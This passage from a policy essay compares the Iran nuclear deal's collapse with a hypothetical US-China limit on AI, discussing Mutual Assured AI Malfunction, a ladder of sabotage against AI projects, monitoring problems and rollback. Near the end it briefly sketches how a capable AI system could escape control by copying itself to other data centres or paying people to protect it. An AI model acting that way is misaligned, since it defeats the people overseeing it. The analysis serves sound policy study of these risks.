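In the memorandum, Iran repeated its pledge never to build nuclear weapons, and the United States promised to end all sanctions. At a minimum, Iran's enriched uranium would be diluted on site under IAEA supervision, and the two sides had 60 days to agree on the future of enrichment. Trump had previously demanded a permanent ban but suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension, while Iran wanted a shorter one. Fighting resumed within two weeks (Davenport, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026), and by late August the two countries were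 no longer negotiating an end to the war (House of Commons Library, *Iran in 2026*, 2026).

American demands have since become vaguer. In October Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity without explaining what that meant. Iran's position has hardened. A deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would stay out of the bombed sites until the war ended for good. A former adviser to the supreme leader said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for "propulsion systems", though he was not announcing a decision. Claims like this make safeguards experts worry about the exception for submarines. Stephen's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to move towards a weapon.

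In early December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed that Iran reopen the strait in exchange for the United States accepting limited enrichment under inspection. He told a conference in Doha on 5 December that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed enrichment up to 3.75%. The treaty contains no such figure, as The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* points out, and he was probably thinking of the JCPOA's 3.67%. Iran's mission in Vienna also rejected the idea that any binding treaty limits enrichment levels, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

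Mediators are still working, but fighting between the two countries has intensified. Iran's parliament is considering a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says the treaty failed to protect Iran. Trump says he will decide on further action after 1 January.

### Three readings of the record

Supporters of the JCPOA say its enrichment cap worked until the United States abandoned the agreement. The timing supports this view, since Iran stayed within the enrichment limits while it received sanctions relief and for about a year after the United States left. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that a verified agreement with real benefits for Iran still has the best chance of keeping it from getting a bomb.

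But two and a half years is a short trial for an agreement meant to last at least fifteen. Even if every party had complied, Iran could have begun replacing its old centrifuges in 2026, and its breakout time would have started to fall. Nobody can know whether Iran would have kept the remaining limits after that.

Opponents reply that the permission to enrich was itself the danger, because it left Iran with centrifuges and people who could run them. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, therefore insists that Iran give up its entire nuclear programme. The speed of Iran's advance supports this argument, since a country with no centrifuges could not have reached 60% enrichment in 21 months.

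Negotiators probably could not have obtained a ban on enrichment in 2015, however. Iran already had about 19,000 centrifuges, a number the agreement reduced, and it has refused to give up enrichment under sanctions, sabotage and bombing. The case is much better evidence for stopping a country before it builds its first enrichment plant than for demanding that it close one it already has.

People also disagree about what military force achieved. The strikes destroyed equipment that had taken years to build, and Iran is not known to have made a bomb since. But David Lammy, then British foreign secretary, told Parliament after the 2025 attack that strikes could not destroy the knowledge Iran had gained over several decades (statement on the website of the MP John Whittingdale).

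The strikes also ended most of the remaining monitoring. A year later, the IAEA could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Iran is also responsible for this, since it is legally bound to admit inspectors and had been cutting monitoring since 2021. But the strikes left inspectors unable to locate a dangerous stockpile that they had previously measured to a tenth of a kilogram.

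On balance, the record supports a cap more than its opponents acknowledge, but a cap works only while both sides benefit from it. Sanctions and bombing have each done Iran great harm, but neither has brought it back under a limit.

### When a deal lasts

Andrew Coe and the political scientist Muhammet Bas model non-proliferation deals as bargaining between a state that could build a bomb and a rival that wants to prevent it. The rival has imperfect information about the programme's progress, and can offer concessions, tolerate the programme or attack. A deal lasts only while each side expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

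A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how the pieces fit together. Let *C* be the value of the concessions to the state that holds back, *B* the value of a bomb, and *W* the cost of getting caught. Let *d* be the chance that the rival detects a secret programme in time to stop it. The state has no reason to cheat if

*C* ≥ (1 − *d*)*B* − *dW*

Suppose *B* is 100 and *W* is 50. If the concessions are worth 20, the rival needs at least a 53% chance of catching a cheat. If it withdraws the concessions, it needs a 67% chance. Inspections and concessions can therefore partly replace each other, but a rival that loses both has to rely on threats.

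The rival must also want the deal to continue, and it will only if it prefers making concessions to risking the war or unrestricted programme that might otherwise follow. In 2018 Trump thought the United States was conceding too much and that pressure would produce better terms, so he withdrew from the deal even though Iran was keeping to its limits.

This simple version covers secret cheating, whereas Iran mostly broke the limits openly. It did so to press for sanctions relief, and Volpe describes states using their nuclear plants to bargain in this way. The calculation is more useful for the period since the strikes. Without inspectors, *d* is lower. The threat of attack deters Iran less if it expects to be attacked anyway, and Iran has reason to doubt any concession it is offered, because both attacks came during negotiations.

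The same weaknesses would affect an AI agreement. A new American or Chinese leader might decide that the other side was gaining more from the limit, and could leave the agreement within days. Neither country could count on sanctions to bring the other back, since both can veto Security Council sanctions and many other countries depend on their economies.

The JCPOA ensured that Iran would need time to rebuild its enrichment programme if the agreement collapsed, because Iran had dismantled or stored most of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. A limit just below superintelligence would let both countries keep their largest data centres and best researchers, and they could use the permitted AI systems to help develop superintelligence as soon as the agreement ended. To create a similar delay, the agreement would have to require both countries to store or dismantle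 chips while it was still in force.

### Threatening sabotage

Some strategists would rather rely on threats than on a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a voluntary halt to fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid. They describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a country that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

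The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. The reasoning behind MAIM is that a rival's superintelligence threatens every other country, because it might kill everyone if the rival can't control it and might let the rival dictate terms if it can. Other governments would therefore act against the project before it was finished, and a government that knows this has little to gain by starting.

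Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly aggressive actions:

1. **Espionage.** Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with the model or its training data, or hackers make a training run fail in ways that look like ordinary bugs.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre.
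5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think a government could not easily protect itself. Missiles can destroy a data centre above ground. One deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

MAIM can work without an agreed limit, because a government will attack any project it considers intolerable. An agreed limit would still help, because companies would know which projects were safe from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and suggest the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections. They also propose building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made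 a similar agreement in 1972, when they restricted missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

They see the standoff as a way to buy time for better verification, and do not expect it to last for decades.

### Whether rivals could see enough

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) finds the idea of deterrence valuable but doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough. Chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest to count, but progress can also come from better algorithms or data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers had spent far less than their American competitors.

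Progress might also be too fast for spies to follow, or spread over many laboratories. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence has probably also learned something about how to build it. Spying could therefore speed up the race it was meant to slow, and each government would have a reason to hide its work or plant false information.

Arnold worries that a government could fail to detect a rival's superintelligence project until it had succeeded, or could mistake a new cloud-computing service for such a project and start a needless war.

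False alarms could outnumber real ones even if the spies were good. Suppose one in twenty of a rival's large AI projects is an attempt at superintelligence, and spies recognise 90% of those attempts but also raise the alarm over 10% of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real attempts and 95 harmless ones, so about two attacks in three would hit the wrong target. If inspections cut false alarms to 1% of ordinary projects, more than four in five attacks would hit real attempts.

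These figures are invented, but a limit just below superintelligence would tend to produce the worse result. Permitted and forbidden projects would use similar chips in similar buildings, and the permitted ones would be far more common.

Iran's experience strengthens Arnold's objection. Before June 2025, inspectors could visit all of Iran's declared sites and measure its uranium precisely, yet governments still disagreed about whether Iran was moving toward building a bomb. After that month's attack, they had much less information for their next decision. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project would probably face the same problem, since the rival would move its work to hidden sites and expel any inspectors.

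Sabotage hasn't deterred Iran very well either. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI training to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment programme. Outside analysts estimate that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, yet Iran had about 19,000 within five years. After the sabotage at Natanz in April 2021, Iran raised its enrichment level to 60% within a week.

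Iran is an imperfect test of MAIM because it could not do comparable damage to American or Israeli nuclear sites, whereas the United States and China could each sabotage the other's data centres. That might make both more cautious about racing, but each attack would also be more dangerous because both have nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI capability could be rolled back

If deterrence failed and somebody crossed the limit, governments' chances of undoing it would depend heavily on timing. An attack during a training run would destroy months of work and waste a great deal of money, but the developers would still have their code, data and experience. They could start again wherever they found enough chips, much as Iran could rebuild its centrifuges.

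Once training was complete, governments would also have to find every copy of the model. Controlling chips would be of limited help. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so 13 NVIDIA H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it. That is fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. Governments that wanted to suppress an existing model would have to track much smaller groups of chips.

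A few chips could run only a limited number of copies, though. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about 10,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person, designing their own successors. Even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A group hiding in a small data centre could not run research on that scale with present methods. Governments that controlled the large data centres could therefore make a stolen or leaked model less dangerous without finding it, as long as the model did not escape human control.

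If people lost control of an AI system, a rollback might be impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to get the process right. A capable system could copy itself to other data centres or pay people to protect it. Even Iran's missing stockpile of enriched uranium is a simpler problem, because uranium cannot move or copy itself.

They also describe a slower way to lose the option of turning back. As companies and armies hand more of their work to AI, people forget how to do it, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. This matters much more for permitted systems than for a forbidden one that somebody has just built, because nobody depends on the forbidden one yet. If governments allowed human-level AI and discovered several years later that it could design superintelligence on a modest budget, they would need to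 lower the limit and withdraw systems that hospitals, banks and ministries used every day.

Iran has refused to close its enrichment plants, although its only working nuclear power station runs on enriched uranium from Russia. The UAE gave up enrichment easily because it had no plants to close. Once their economies relied on human-level AI, governments would probably find it just as hard to withdraw as Iran has found enrichment, so a limit set too high at the start might be very difficult to lower.

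Cutting off the supply of chips would be the most practical form of rollback. The files and the knowledge would survive, but chips fail, and a country that could not replace them would lose the ability to train or run the largest models. This would take years, and better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needed. The cutoff would also require the few countries that control chip production to keep working together after the agreement had failed.
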